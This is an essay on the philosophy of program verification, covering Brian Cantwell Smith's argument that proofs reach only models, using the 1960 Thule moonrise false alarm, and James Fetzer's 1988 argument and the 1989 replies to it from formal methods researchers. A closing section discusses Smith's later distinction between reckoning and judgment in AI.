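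The objection about specifications has lost much less of its force. Experts can read the Exponential Time Hypothesis in a minute and see whether a Lean theorem refutes it. A commenter on Gasarch's post similarly observed that people could check that the computer had proved the right statement of Hales's theorem, however long the proof. But the commenter thought that for most software, writing down the right statement is infeasible and the requirements keep changing. Gavran's essay points to newer specification languages that let people explore unusual cases before they commit to a specification, which should catch some mistakes. A machine could now confirm that a payroll program applies all 3,000 rates as specified, but somebody who knows what the railway owes its staff would still have to read the rates.

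## Smith's argument that a proof reaches only a model of the world

An expert reading a payroll specification may catch a wrong rate, but nobody can look for a mistake that has not occurred to them. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* centers on a mistake of this second kind. Smith told a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war that they could not sleep more easily even if every program in the missile-warning and launch systems had a proof of correctness.

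### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the rising moon on its radar and reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. As Smith told the story, common sense prevailed at an informal conference on the threat, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The system had only recently gone into service, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

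Smith relied on a 1972 book that had itself relied on newspapers. Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the US Air Defense Command, confirms the main facts. The moonrise set off alarm level five, then the highest, at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) in Colorado, days after the station began work. But Ray gives a different reason for the officers' disbelief. He says the system had not predicted where any missile would land. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a secret Pentagon-funded history from 1975 by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason. It adds that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false.

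Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a Canadian air marshal needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false, about as long as the shortest warning the station's designers had planned for. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats a claim that the system reported a 99.9% certainty of attack, and notes that the sources disagree about whether the officers were calm or close to panic. Military historians had some reason to prefer the calm version. Still, Smith's version is a little too simple, because the officers did not have to rely only on what they knew about Khrushchev's travels. The system's output was also missing impact points, which is the best-documented reason for their doubts.

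A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of the Thule radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, takes 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds, according to Time magazine. By then the radar had sent out more pulses, and if the moon's echo was timed from one of those, it would seem to come from something much closer.

The designers had thought about harmless objects in the sky. The Air Force ordered the system because of the first Sputnik, and in November 1957, a month after the satellite's launch, it required the system to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, Ray reports. The requirement did not mention the moon. Money may also have played a part. The original plan gave Thule three tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force dropped them from the first phase to save money, and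 work on a single one began only that October. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but then electrical interference, some of it from vehicles near the antennas, caused more false alarms. Orbiting satellites and their fragments later triggered others until a modification in July 1961.

### Program, model and world

Smith explained such failures with a diagram of three things in a row:

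```
program  <---->  model  <---->  world
```

People who design a computer system first form a model of the problem, then write the program in terms of that model. A traffic-light controller, for instance, relies on a model in which vehicles contain a certain amount of metal and take a certain time to cross. Bicycles don't fit this model because they contain too little iron for the detectors under the road. Neither did a tractor Smith once saw, which was only halfway over a junction when the cross-traffic got a green light.

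Smith did not think better designers could avoid leaving things out, because a model that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world itself. But computers act in the world, whatever their models omit, because, as he put it, "we plug them in". When a program sets a drug dosage, the drug goes into the whole patient, including any organ the program does not represent.

Logicians have a precise theory of the link between program and model, called model theory, which defines when a formal statement is true of a mathematical structure. In Hoare's division example, the structure is the whole numbers, and the proof shows that the final values of q and r have the right relation to x and y. If x stands for the crates in a warehouse and y for the lorries outside, the proof does not establish that someone counted the crates properly or that the lorries are all the same size. Smith held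 that "we have no theory" of the link between model and world. Logicians had developed their methods in the first half of the twentieth century mainly for mathematics and physics, and in mathematics the model is more or less the subject itself. Nobody agreed on what a theory for other subjects would look like, or whether it could be formal.

Experimental scientists spend much of their time comparing models with the world, so this claim is too strong if taken literally. Smith himself allowed for such comparisons. A factory robot that reaches for a wheel can use force sensors to check whether the wheel is where its model placed it. But nobody can deduce, before acting, that a model contains everything that will matter.

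### When the specification misses the intention

Part of Smith's argument would hold even if models were perfect, because a specification may fail to express what people want. He imagined a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, because the program always returns 1 and C, and 1 × C = C.

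The obvious fix is to require that neither A nor B be 1. But a program that returns −1 and −14, whose product is also 14, still meets the new specification.

Smith left the example there, but one can finish it by requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1. A prime such as 7 has no such factors, so the specification also needs a precondition that C is not prime and is at least 4. The only permitted answers for 14 are then 2 and 7, in either order. It took three attempts and a precondition to state a one-line requirement, but for a problem in arithmetic the repairs do end.

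In a large organisation, it may be unclear whose intention counts. Smith described a chain that starts with people who want peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician whose program has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program can do exactly what the technician intended without helping to bring peace.

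Smith still saw value in proofs. Trying to prove a program correct forces people to spell out their model, and they often find bugs along the way. But if the attempt fails, the specification may be at fault as easily as the program. De Millo and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 1979, when they wrote that people adjust the program and the specification to fit each other.

### When the model misses the world

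The moonrise was a different sort of failure. Everyone involved agreed that the system should warn of missiles and nothing else, but the designers' model left out the moon. Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof, both written in terms of that model, would have led anyone to notice the omission.

He imagined a contract for a refrigerator to show how hard it is to do better. The buyer wants wording so precise that any product that satisfies it will be acceptable. The refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or throws projectiles at whoever opens the door. Like the factoring example, these are cases of omission, and the buyer could add a clause for each as it came to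 mind.

The contract also sets requirements that no refrigerator can meet. A customer might put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature, or turn the refrigerator upside down, take it into outer space, spin it at 10,000 revolutions per minute or unplug it. In each case we would blame the customer. But to exclude these cases, the contract would have to describe the kitchen, the power supply and the customer as well as the refrigerator. Researchers later tried to include such surroundings in the proof by modelling them too, but somebody still has to decide what the larger model will contain. People fill the gaps in ordinary contracts with common sense, which, as Smith pointed out, programs did not have.

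Smith accepted that some subjects are easier to model than others. Warehouse stock and flight paths near an airport involve fairly regular sets of objects and relations, unlike negotiations between hostile governments. Telephone companies could model connections and even statistical patterns of use, but not what callers were talking about.

### Simulation and "relative consistency"

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers hoped that simulation could replace a real test. Smith replied that a simulation tests only the link between the program and the model. The programmers who write a simulator decide what its sky contains. If they include missiles and decoys but don't think of the moon, a warning program can pass every simulated attack and still fail when the real moon rises. *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of Thule, reports that the moon was the only real target NORAD's display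 board showed over the years, among countless simulated ones.

A separate team may, however, put something into the simulator that the designers forgot. The test will then expose a difference between the two models, but it can't expose anything that both teams forgot.

Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result of a proof correctness, because a proof does not check the model against the world. He wanted computer scientists to call the result relative consistency, because a proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible.

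Smith had a good reason for wanting a more modest name than "correctness", but the name he proposed understates what the proof shows. A program that prints two random numbers is compatible with the factoring specification, because the numbers might happen to multiply to C, but it is incorrect because they usually won't. A proof of correctness has to show that every run satisfies the specification, as Smith's own definition of such a proof requires. Computer scientists kept using the word "correctness".

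### Reliability and judgment

Smith noticed that we do not ask people to be correct in this sense. A soldier going to war in an earlier age might have been told to obey his commander, help his comrades and honour his country, but a court martial could still convict him if he murdered civilians on an officer's orders. We expect people to recognise when their instructions no longer fit the situation. We praise those who do as reliable or as having good judgment, and use the word "correct" only for single actions.

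People mostly accept a program because it has worked well in real use for a long time, even if it sometimes failed along the way. Smith regarded a proof as "at best added insurance" on top of that experience. The missile defence software could gain such experience only in a nuclear war.

Smith also doubted that people could judge well when given too little time. He argued that we should be uneasy about a plan for either a computer or a person to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

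Later false alarms support Smith's point, though he got one slightly wrong. He wrote that an operator had mounted a training tape on a computer that then happened to go into service. That was roughly the Pentagon's explanation at the time, but the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls it a distortion. On 9 November 1979, data from test software somehow reached NORAD's live warning display, and engineers could never reproduce the failure. The President's security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. A minute before he meant to wake the President, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had reported no launches. The following June, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros in the missile count with 2s, and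 commanders held back because the sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

In these cases, as in 1960, people had something to compare the alarm with and a few minutes to do it. Their judgment would have been much less useful if they had had only one screen and ten seconds.

### Ladkin's reply

Eleven years later, Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who collected reports of accidents with computer-controlled aircraft, replied in detail in *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996). He agreed that a proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend. He wrote that almost everybody in software engineering already accepted this, including those who worked on verification. But he objected to Smith's general reason for it, that every program depends on a model and every model distorts its subject.

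Ladkin saw no support for Smith's remark that all abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, because a statement can leave out details and still be true. He contrasted a model aeroplane with the number five. Engineers test a tenth-scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel because air flows over it much as it flows over the real one, despite the differences in size and materials. They need evidence that the two are alike in the ways that matter to the test. Counting five oranges in a bowl does not involve building an imitation of them. The count omits their colour and taste, but it is exactly true. So is the statement that a jacket is red, even if the speaker does not mention its pockets.

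He was right that an incomplete description can be entirely true, but the omission can still do harm. In the tractor example, the controller correctly registered that a vehicle had entered the junction, but the lights changed too soon because the controller had no information about the tractor's speed.

Ladkin's argument is strongest for mathematical software. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers deals only with numbers, so there is nothing outside mathematics for its model to leave out, and people can establish that the requirement is the right one. Smith had conceded in passing that the relation between model and world is "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. The same reasoning applies to the factoring program once someone has corrected its specification.

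The machine may still break, and Ladkin dealt with this by weakening the specification. If P is what the system should do, the specification can be "P, or the hardware has failed". If the system then does something other than P, its owner knows that the hardware is at fault. A specification can treat human operators similarly, by requiring P only if they follow their instructions. Ladkin pointed out that parts of the Airbus A320's flight crew manual already existed in formal notation.

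Such clauses are valuable because they make a proof's assumptions visible. A refrigerator contract could similarly say "if upright and plugged in". But these clauses cover only conditions that somebody has thought of. The Air Force could have added "if the moon is below the horizon" to its requirement in 1957, but anyone who thought to write that clause would have told the engineers to account for the moon.

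Ladkin also borrowed an argument that Bishop Berkeley used against John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that we perceive only ideas of things. Berkeley objected that we could then never find out whether the ideas resemble the things. Ladkin argued that if people knew the world only through models, they could not tell a good model from a bad one. Since they can, he concluded, they must have some direct access to the world and could in some cases describe it in a specification without a model in between.

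This counts against the view that we have access only to our models, but Smith did not hold that view. He thought people discover faults in their models by acting and seeing what happens. Someone can also have access to a thing and forget to mention it, as the people who wrote the 1957 requirement did with the moon.

Smith and Ladkin largely agreed about the systems that worried Smith. Ladkin accepted that for a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system there may be no precise way to establish that the requirements match what the users want. Smith was wrong to write as if the same held for every program, and his account of abstraction is too sweeping. His main point still holds wherever a program acts on things that its designers cannot list completely. Barwise drew on conversations with Smith about modelling in his 1989 review of the quarrel over Fetzer's article. Edgar Daylight finds the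 same concerns in a later *Communications* column by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

### Reckoning and judgment in AI

Smith returned to the subject of judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), his last book before his death in 2025. He used "reckoning" to mean the manipulation of representations by a system that does not understand what they are about. He described judgment as "deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*. He thought AI systems were already very good at reckoning, but that none of the current approaches would give them judgment.

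Lucy Keer describes one of Smith's examples in a 2022 review, *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot.

Smith gave a human example for contrast in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and he would look for the mistake. A person with judgment defers to the world over any description of it, and will give up a whole way of describing it if necessary. "There is no total world model", he wrote, restating his 1985 argument.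 In place of the soldier he used as an example in 1985, he described a child who lets a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!"

His view of the technology had changed, though. Early AI programs started from ready-made categories, like the specifications he had criticised. He thought machine learning retained far more of the world's detail, such as a tumour's density and shape as well as the label "lung cancer". A learned model may therefore omit less than one engineers write by hand. He still denied that any finite model could include everything relevant.

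Melanie Mitchell (2026) recalls in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that Smith most feared people would use reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment. She thinks his verdict on AI remains true. Geoffrey Hinton, a friend of Smith's and one of the founders of modern machine learning, told the University of Toronto that he and Smith "completely disagreed" about intelligence, and that chatbots understand what they are saying in the same way people do. Smith's book does little to settle the disagreement. Keer could not always tell whether Smith was describing a specific mechanism or only sketching what a future theory should explain, and without a clearer account it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong.

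The case against calling what a proof establishes "correctness" does not depend on which of them was right. Smith wrote in 1985 that even if someone built a genuinely responsible computer in another thousand years, it would sometimes do the wrong thing, because it too would have to reason with models that leave things out.

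## Fetzer's argument that no proof can guarantee a machine's behaviour

Smith doubted that the models behind computer systems would match the patients, missiles and traffic they represented. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, raised a similar doubt about the computer itself. He argued that even when a specification captures exactly what people want, a proof that a program meets it cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do.

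### The argument in steps

In the abstract of *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988), he wrote that algorithms are "logical structures" and therefore suitable for deductive proof. Programs are "causal models of those structures" and are not. Together with the replies he wrote over the next two years, this gives the following argument:

1. An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish its properties with certainty.
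2. A program that runs is a cause, because it makes things happen in a physical machine.
3. A proof about what the program will do has to assume axioms that describe how the machine carries out instructions.
4. Only experience can show whether a particular machine obeys those axioms, and experience never makes its future behaviour certain.
5. Therefore no proof can guarantee how the program will perform.

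When Hoare's division program divides 17 by 5, its last pass should subtract 5 from 7 and get 2. If a faulty circuit gives 3 instead, the loop still stops and the machine reports quotient 3 and remainder 3, although 3·5 + 3 is 18. The proof is still valid, but one of its axioms is false for this machine.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. In his March 1989 reply to *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), the protest with ten signatories, Fetzer complained that his critics had missed this distinction. Someone can check on paper that the division proof is valid, but its soundness as an argument about the computer on the desk depends on the circuits.

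Real processors do have such faults. *Philosophical aspects of program verification* (Fetzer, 1991) cites a New York Times report from October 1989 headlined "Top-of-Line Intel Chip Is Flawed". A proof of a program's correctness completed that September, on the assumption that the chip worked as described, would not have revealed the flaw.

Paul Tenney's *Philosophical Interests in Program Verification* lists four senses of "program" from Fetzer's 1988 article: an algorithm, an encoding of one, an encoding that a compiler can translate, and an encoding that a machine can also execute. Fetzer thought that conclusive proofs were possible for the first two, which concern only abstract machines, but not for the others. In 1999, discussing Smith's paper, he divided programming languages in a similar way, writing that high-level languages model abstract machines while low-level ones model physical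 machines. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of thing a program is, but step 4 does not depend on the answer, because somebody still has to find out whether the machine obeys the axioms.

### Absolute and relative verification

Fetzer called a verification absolute if it is conclusive, and held that only abstract objects can be verified in this way. A relative verification can apply to a physical system, but it is never conclusive because it depends on premises that experience might disprove. In a passage that Barwise quotes, Fetzer wrote that people can know a computer's behaviour only with "the uncertainty that attends empirical knowledge". Fetzer and Smith used the word "relative" differently. Smith's "relative consistency" is a relation between two formal descriptions, so Fetzer would have counted a proof of it as absolute.

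The two kinds of verification use different kinds of reasoning. As Tenney explains Fetzer's account, the conclusion of a deductive argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and further information makes the argument neither stronger nor weaker. By contrast, someone who concludes from a thousand correct divisions that the next will also be correct goes beyond the evidence. Another success strengthens that argument, and a failure weakens it.

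Inconclusive evidence can still be strong. Suppose a processor has done a million billion subtractions without an error, which takes about twelve days at a billion a second. If errors occur at random, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below three in a million billion. A program that needs a billion subtractions then has less than a three-in-a-million chance of an error occurring in them. A proof that a program works if the subtractions are correct lets us apply this evidence to the program before anyone has run it.

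That estimate can be badly wrong if the chip's design is faulty. A design fault may cause errors only for particular numbers, and a processor could run for years before processing them.

Testing does not isolate the program either. *Computational Intention* discusses someone who runs a program for Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, to see if it behaves as predicted. The run also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. People might prove some of these correct, but the paper agrees with Fetzer that "there will always be some physical residue" to check in another way.

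### Proofs and proof sketches

Fetzer agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that program verification could not do what its supporters promised, but he thought their reason was wrong. He defined a proof as a sequence of formulas ending with the theorem, in which each formula is either given or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematical journals mostly print what he called proof sketches, which leave out many of the steps. In his view, the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described in 1979 is how mathematicians decide which sketches to accept.

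In Fetzer's view, acceptance by other people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valid. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years although it was invalid, so acceptance is not sufficient. Nor is it necessary, since a 20,000-line proof that nobody reads may contain no mistakes.

This answers anyone who thinks that an unread proof cannot be valid, but not the 1979 paper's main question, which was why anybody should believe such a proof. Proof checkers have since answered much of that question. Fetzer's objection has held up better, because even a perfect checker examines formulas and not circuits.

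Barwise objected to Fetzer's definition of proof, since people proved theorems for thousands of years before logicians described formal proofs. Mathematicians also often prove one case and observe that the others follow by symmetry, and he knew of no formal system with a general rule that allowed this. He thought Fetzer had confused a mathematical model of proof with proof itself, although Fetzer was careful to separate computers from their models. Barwise may well have been right, but his objection doesn't defeat Fetzer's 1988 argument, because an informal proof gives no more certainty about a circuit than a formal one.

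### How much Fetzer denied

Fetzer ends the abstract by denying that program verification could succeed, even in theory, as a "generally applicable and completely reliable method" of guaranteeing how programs will perform. The claim is strong but carefully limited, so someone can accept it and still think that proofs make programs much more dependable.

Many readers thought Fetzer had gone further. Barwise reports a summary from one of the 1989 letters that ended by claiming there was little to gain and much to lose from fruitless efforts to guarantee the reliability of programs. Fetzer called the summary reasonable, so long as its account of the purpose of verification described what supporters believed. Yet in his reply to *Editorial Process Verification* he denied having called verification useless or harmful. He said his point was that people should not pursue it "in the false belief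 that it can" guarantee performance. The two statements are consistent if the fruitless efforts are only those that aim at a guarantee, but researchers in the field understandably did not read him that way.

In the same reply he distinguished pure mathematics from applied mathematics, which describes structures that are supposed to have physical counterparts. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), an ill-tempered message to an internet discussion group, he said he had always accepted that program verification has a place in applied mathematics, and cited pages of the 1988 article in support.

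He set out his position most clearly the next day in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), where he judged eight claims.

| Claim | Fetzer's verdict |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs can give an absolute guarantee of a program's performance | False |
| Formal proofs can give only relative, inconclusive evidence of it | True |
| Formal proofs should be the only method of assessing reliability | False |
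| Formal proofs should be the main method | False |
| Formal proofs should be one method among several | True |
| Every verification requires a formal proof | False |
| Every verification requires a proof sketch | Open to debate |
| Every verification requires deductive reasoning | True |

He added that people could safely rely on formal assessment alone for a Nintendo game, but not for radiation therapy. His opponent in the exchange, Charlie Martin of Duke University, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". Martin was even more cautious about the game, because a proof cannot show whether people will enjoy it.

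Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, objected to the word "inconclusive". He wrote that nothing gives an absolute guarantee, certainly not testing, but that a proof does allow people to conclude that a program is free of simple coding errors. He gave the example of an X-ray machine that, as he understood it, had killed patients by emitting too much power. He would have made the one routine that turns on the power check the requested amount against a limit first, so that he would know the program could never instruct the machine to give a fatal dose.

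Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the Therac-25 accidents, corrected Johnson. She wrote that the machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. Even if Johnson had proved everything he wanted to prove about the power, patients would still have received the overdose.

### Whether anyone had promised a guarantee

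Martin complained mainly that Fetzer had refuted something nobody in the field believed. He said the point was as widely known as the fact that ice melts, and he quoted two books within reach of his desk. Berg and colleagues had written in 1982 that there is no "bottom line" at which one can show that running a program is guaranteed to produce the desired effect. In 1985 Donald Good, later one of the ten signatories, listed ways in which a proved program might still misbehave, including compiler or hardware malfunctions, and concluded that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

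Fetzer answered that he had been attacking Hoare's position, not the whole field. Hoare had described a mathematical proof as "technically, a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs", though he added that it would never be effective in practice without the right attitudes and management. Martin himself cited a paper in which Hoare held that a proved program no longer needs tests, and called this "folly". Hoare had therefore expressed the view Fetzer attacked, but the textbooks did not share it, and Fetzer's article would have been fairer to the field if it had quoted Good and Berg.

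### Ladkin's refrigerator

Peter Ladkin, who had replied to Smith, thought he could refute Fetzer in two lines. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, so he chose a specification that nothing can violate:

not (P and not P)

P can be any statement, such as "the light is on". No behaviour of any machine makes P both true and false, so every machine satisfies the specification. Ladkin's example was his refrigerator, which he asked readers to imagine contained a microprocessor. The proof covers the program, the chip and the refrigerator, and would remain correct even if the refrigerator exploded. In Ladkin (2019), *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, he wrote that Fetzer's argument failed because Fetzer had "completely omitted considering specifications".

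The example refutes Fetzer's statement, in the passage Barwise quotes, that only inconclusive verifications are possible for physical things, because it is a conclusive one. But it does not refute the claim in Fetzer's abstract, because a method that works only for empty specifications is not "generally applicable".

Ladkin also considered the specification that his refrigerator should keep things cold. The refrigerator failed to meet it because it had no plug, a fact that no one could have learned by logic alone, without inspecting the refrigerator. The same is true of any specification that some physical behaviour could violate. A proof that a machine will meet it must show that the machine will not behave in that way, which requires a premise about the machine that logic cannot supply.

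The empty requirement probably does not count as a specification. According to *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specifications give people the criteria for judging whether a system has malfunctioned. A requirement that allows every behaviour gives no such criterion.

Ladkin also had a more useful case in mind, a purely mathematical program whose specification includes the escape clause from his reply to Smith. The program must give the right answer unless the hardware has failed. If "failed" means any departure from the circuit design, and someone has proved that the design gives right answers, then again no behaviour can violate the specification. Such a proof still does not guarantee that the right number will appear, and that was the guarantee Fetzer said nobody could have.

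### Bridges, orbits and E = mc²

In 1989 J Strother Moore, a leading researcher on machine-checked proof, described the result of such work as a "startling claim" that the whole system will meet its specification as long as the gates match their formal model. Fetzer quoted this at a debate in 1990 and remarked that people would still have to establish that the model suited the physical world. Martin replied that a mathematically analysed car engine will likewise behave as predicted if its components behave as modelled, and that nobody would object to that. He thought Fetzer's argument, taken literally, called into question "all applied math" that people use to make physical predictions.

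Fetzer's argument applies to any statement about the physical world. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made the general point in the 1930s, in *Testability and Meaning*, and credited Karl Popper with explaining it in detail. Such a statement implies an infinite number of predictions, so nobody can verify it completely. Further tests can only confirm it by degrees. Calculation therefore cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand or where a satellite will be next week.

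Fetzer's argument also applies to bridges, and its conclusion is true of them, since bridges that passed their calculations have fallen down. The argument therefore does not prove too much. The comparison still damages Fetzer's case, because it removes any special reason to distrust proofs about programs. Barwise concluded that Fetzer had found only the limits of applied mathematics in general. Fetzer could fairly answer that bridge engineers do not say they have proved a bridge correct.

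Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had signed one of the critical letters of 1989, returned to the question in March 2025. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) begins with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns to expect food from the man who will one day wring its neck. Scientists also rely on the past, and no theory can guarantee that nature will behave the same way tomorrow. Newton's theorems are about a mathematical model of the planets. They cannot explain an electron, but they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson points out that E = mc² is a theorem too, and that its physical effects can be "quite dramatic". He therefore finds it odd to argue that a proof about an abstract program is no guide to a real computer.

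E = mc² fails as a counterexample because physicists derive it from assumptions that they accept because of experiments, which makes it a relative verification in Fetzer's sense. Paulson's own account of Newton supports Fetzer's premise that mathematics alone cannot establish whether a model fits. But the example also shows how much confidence a relative verification can deserve, which Fetzer's vocabulary tends to obscure. The evidence for the equation includes nuclear explosions, and it is not "inconclusive" in the ordinary sense.

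Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who claims that verification allows us to abandon testing altogether. By Martin's account Hoare had made such a claim, and McCarthy had come close to it when he hoped "almost to eliminate debugging". Against people who want both proofs and tests, the argument has little force. (Fetzer later became notorious for denying that the Sandy Hook school shooting took place. Paulson and Ladkin both mention this, but it has no bearing on what he wrote in 1988.)

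The remaining question is how well the models fit in practice. Barwise thought that models of computers were in "above average shape", because people build the machines and know in detail how they work. Designers also make circuits that treat a range of voltages as the same 0 or 1, so small physical variations usually don't change the result.

But bridges also have an advantage. Barwise pointed out that when the world is continuous enough, axioms that are nearly true lead to conclusions that are nearly true. An engineer who slightly overestimates the strength of steel gets a slightly weaker bridge, and can allow for such errors by using more steel. Programs do not behave continuously, so a single wrong bit can ruin the result.

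Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how his team tests seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions. Klein said the team tests code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests code it has already proved correct, to check whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

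## The replies of formal methods researchers in 1989

Fetzer's leading critics in 1989 agreed with him that a proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do, but they disputed whether anyone had promised such a guarantee and how much its absence mattered. Many of them were furious. As Barwise pointed out, people were spending millions of dollars a year on verification, and Fetzer had called its premise false. Some letter writers accused him of knowing nothing about the subject. Others found merit in the article, and one complained that it did not go nearly far enough.

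### The straw man charge

Mark Ardis of the Software Engineering Institute and nine others, including Donald Good, David Gries and Nancy Leveson, signed the fiercest letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that Fetzer had set up a straw man by claiming that verification aims to guarantee absolutely how a program will run on hardware. They complained that he cited nobody who had this goal and hardly mentioned the field's literature. They listed works that state the limits of proof carefully, among them Good's 1985 article and a report by Avra Cohn on the Viper microprocessor.

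The ten also accused Fetzer of plain errors. He had written that programs in assembly language, which closely follows a machine's instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. They replied that this was untrue and that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. They added that his argument would count equally against any research that analyses programs without running them, including most of theoretical computer science. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and said its "pretentious and ponderous style" might lead uninformed readers to take it seriously.

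Fetzer called the ten researchers "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. He answered that he had been attacking Hoare's position, so his target was a straw man only if that position was one. He admitted that his sentence about assembly language "may be literally false", but said he had been discussing programs like those in cruise missiles, which can reprogram themselves on the way to the target. He suggested that the ten ride along on future flights and verify the new programs as they appeared.

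Fetzer's joke doesn't support his claim about assembly language, because a program that rewrites itself in flight is hard to verify in any language. The ten researchers were right on this point. Fetzer made a better argument about compilers and hardware, which he pointed out are physical systems too, so only relative verification applies to them. A proof about a compiler removes one assumption from the proof of a program, and a proof about a circuit design removes another, but neither shows that the finished chip follows the design.

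Even if the straw man charge were entirely justified, it would not refute Fetzer's argument, because his critics were saying that his conclusion was true and already well known. Good knew it well, but some prominent people still hoped for more from proofs than he did. In his September memo *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) still described the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on particular cases, though he acknowledged that machines sometimes fail.

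The ten also blamed the magazine's editors. Peter Denning, the editor-in-chief, replied that the manuscript could have gone to John Rushby, who handled dependable computing, or to Rob Kling, who handled the social aspects of computing. The executive editor chose Kling because the article claimed to deal mainly with verification and social processes. Kling got reviews from four well-known computer scientists. He and the reviewers took Fetzer through four rounds of revision before Kling recommended publication. Denning said this was more rigorous than the association's policy required.

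Denning didn't name the reviewers or say whether any of them worked on verification. A specialist would probably have asked Fetzer to cite people like Good, which would have removed the strongest basis for the complaint. Denning also announced that Rushby was organising a special section on the best work in the field, and credited Fetzer's article with prompting it.

### Physical gates and Boolean functions

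William Bevier, Michael K. Smith and William Young replied more calmly in the same issue. (Michael Smith is not the Brian Cantwell Smith who wrote about the moonrise at Thule.) Barwise gives their summary of Fetzer's argument, roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical way of guaranteeing how a program will perform.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but impossible for programs, which a machine can execute.
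3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs.

Bevier and his colleagues rejected the first step. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims to make very accurate predictions about programs running on computers.

They answered the second step by looking at what computers are made of. A processor consists largely of small circuits called gates. An AND gate should output 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The Boolean function AND is the mathematical rule for those outputs. Suppose someone proves that a program meets its specification, that the compiler preserves the program's meaning, and that a network of Boolean functions carries out the compiled instructions. The main thing left to learn from experience is whether the physical gates follow those functions. Bevier and his colleagues conceded that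 they do not always, but thought the gap was "sufficiently small to render Fetzer's objections inconsequential".

The more gate operations a computation uses, the smaller each gate's chance of error has to be. Suppose each gate makes an error once in 10¹⁸ operations. If a program takes a billion steps and a million gates work at every step, it uses 10¹⁵ gate operations, and the chance of an error is about one in a thousand. At a billion steps a second, the machine would make an error roughly every 17 minutes. Computers that run for months without visible trouble must have much more reliable gates or ways of correcting their errors. For random faults, Bevier and his colleagues were right that the gap is usually tiny, but the evidence for this comes from experience, as Fetzer said it must.

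Fetzer's critics went too far in claiming that to deny any relation between a physical AND gate and its Boolean function is to assert "the impossibility of physical science". Fetzer had denied only that the relation could be certain. His critics objected that he was attacking a straw man, but they misrepresented his position too.

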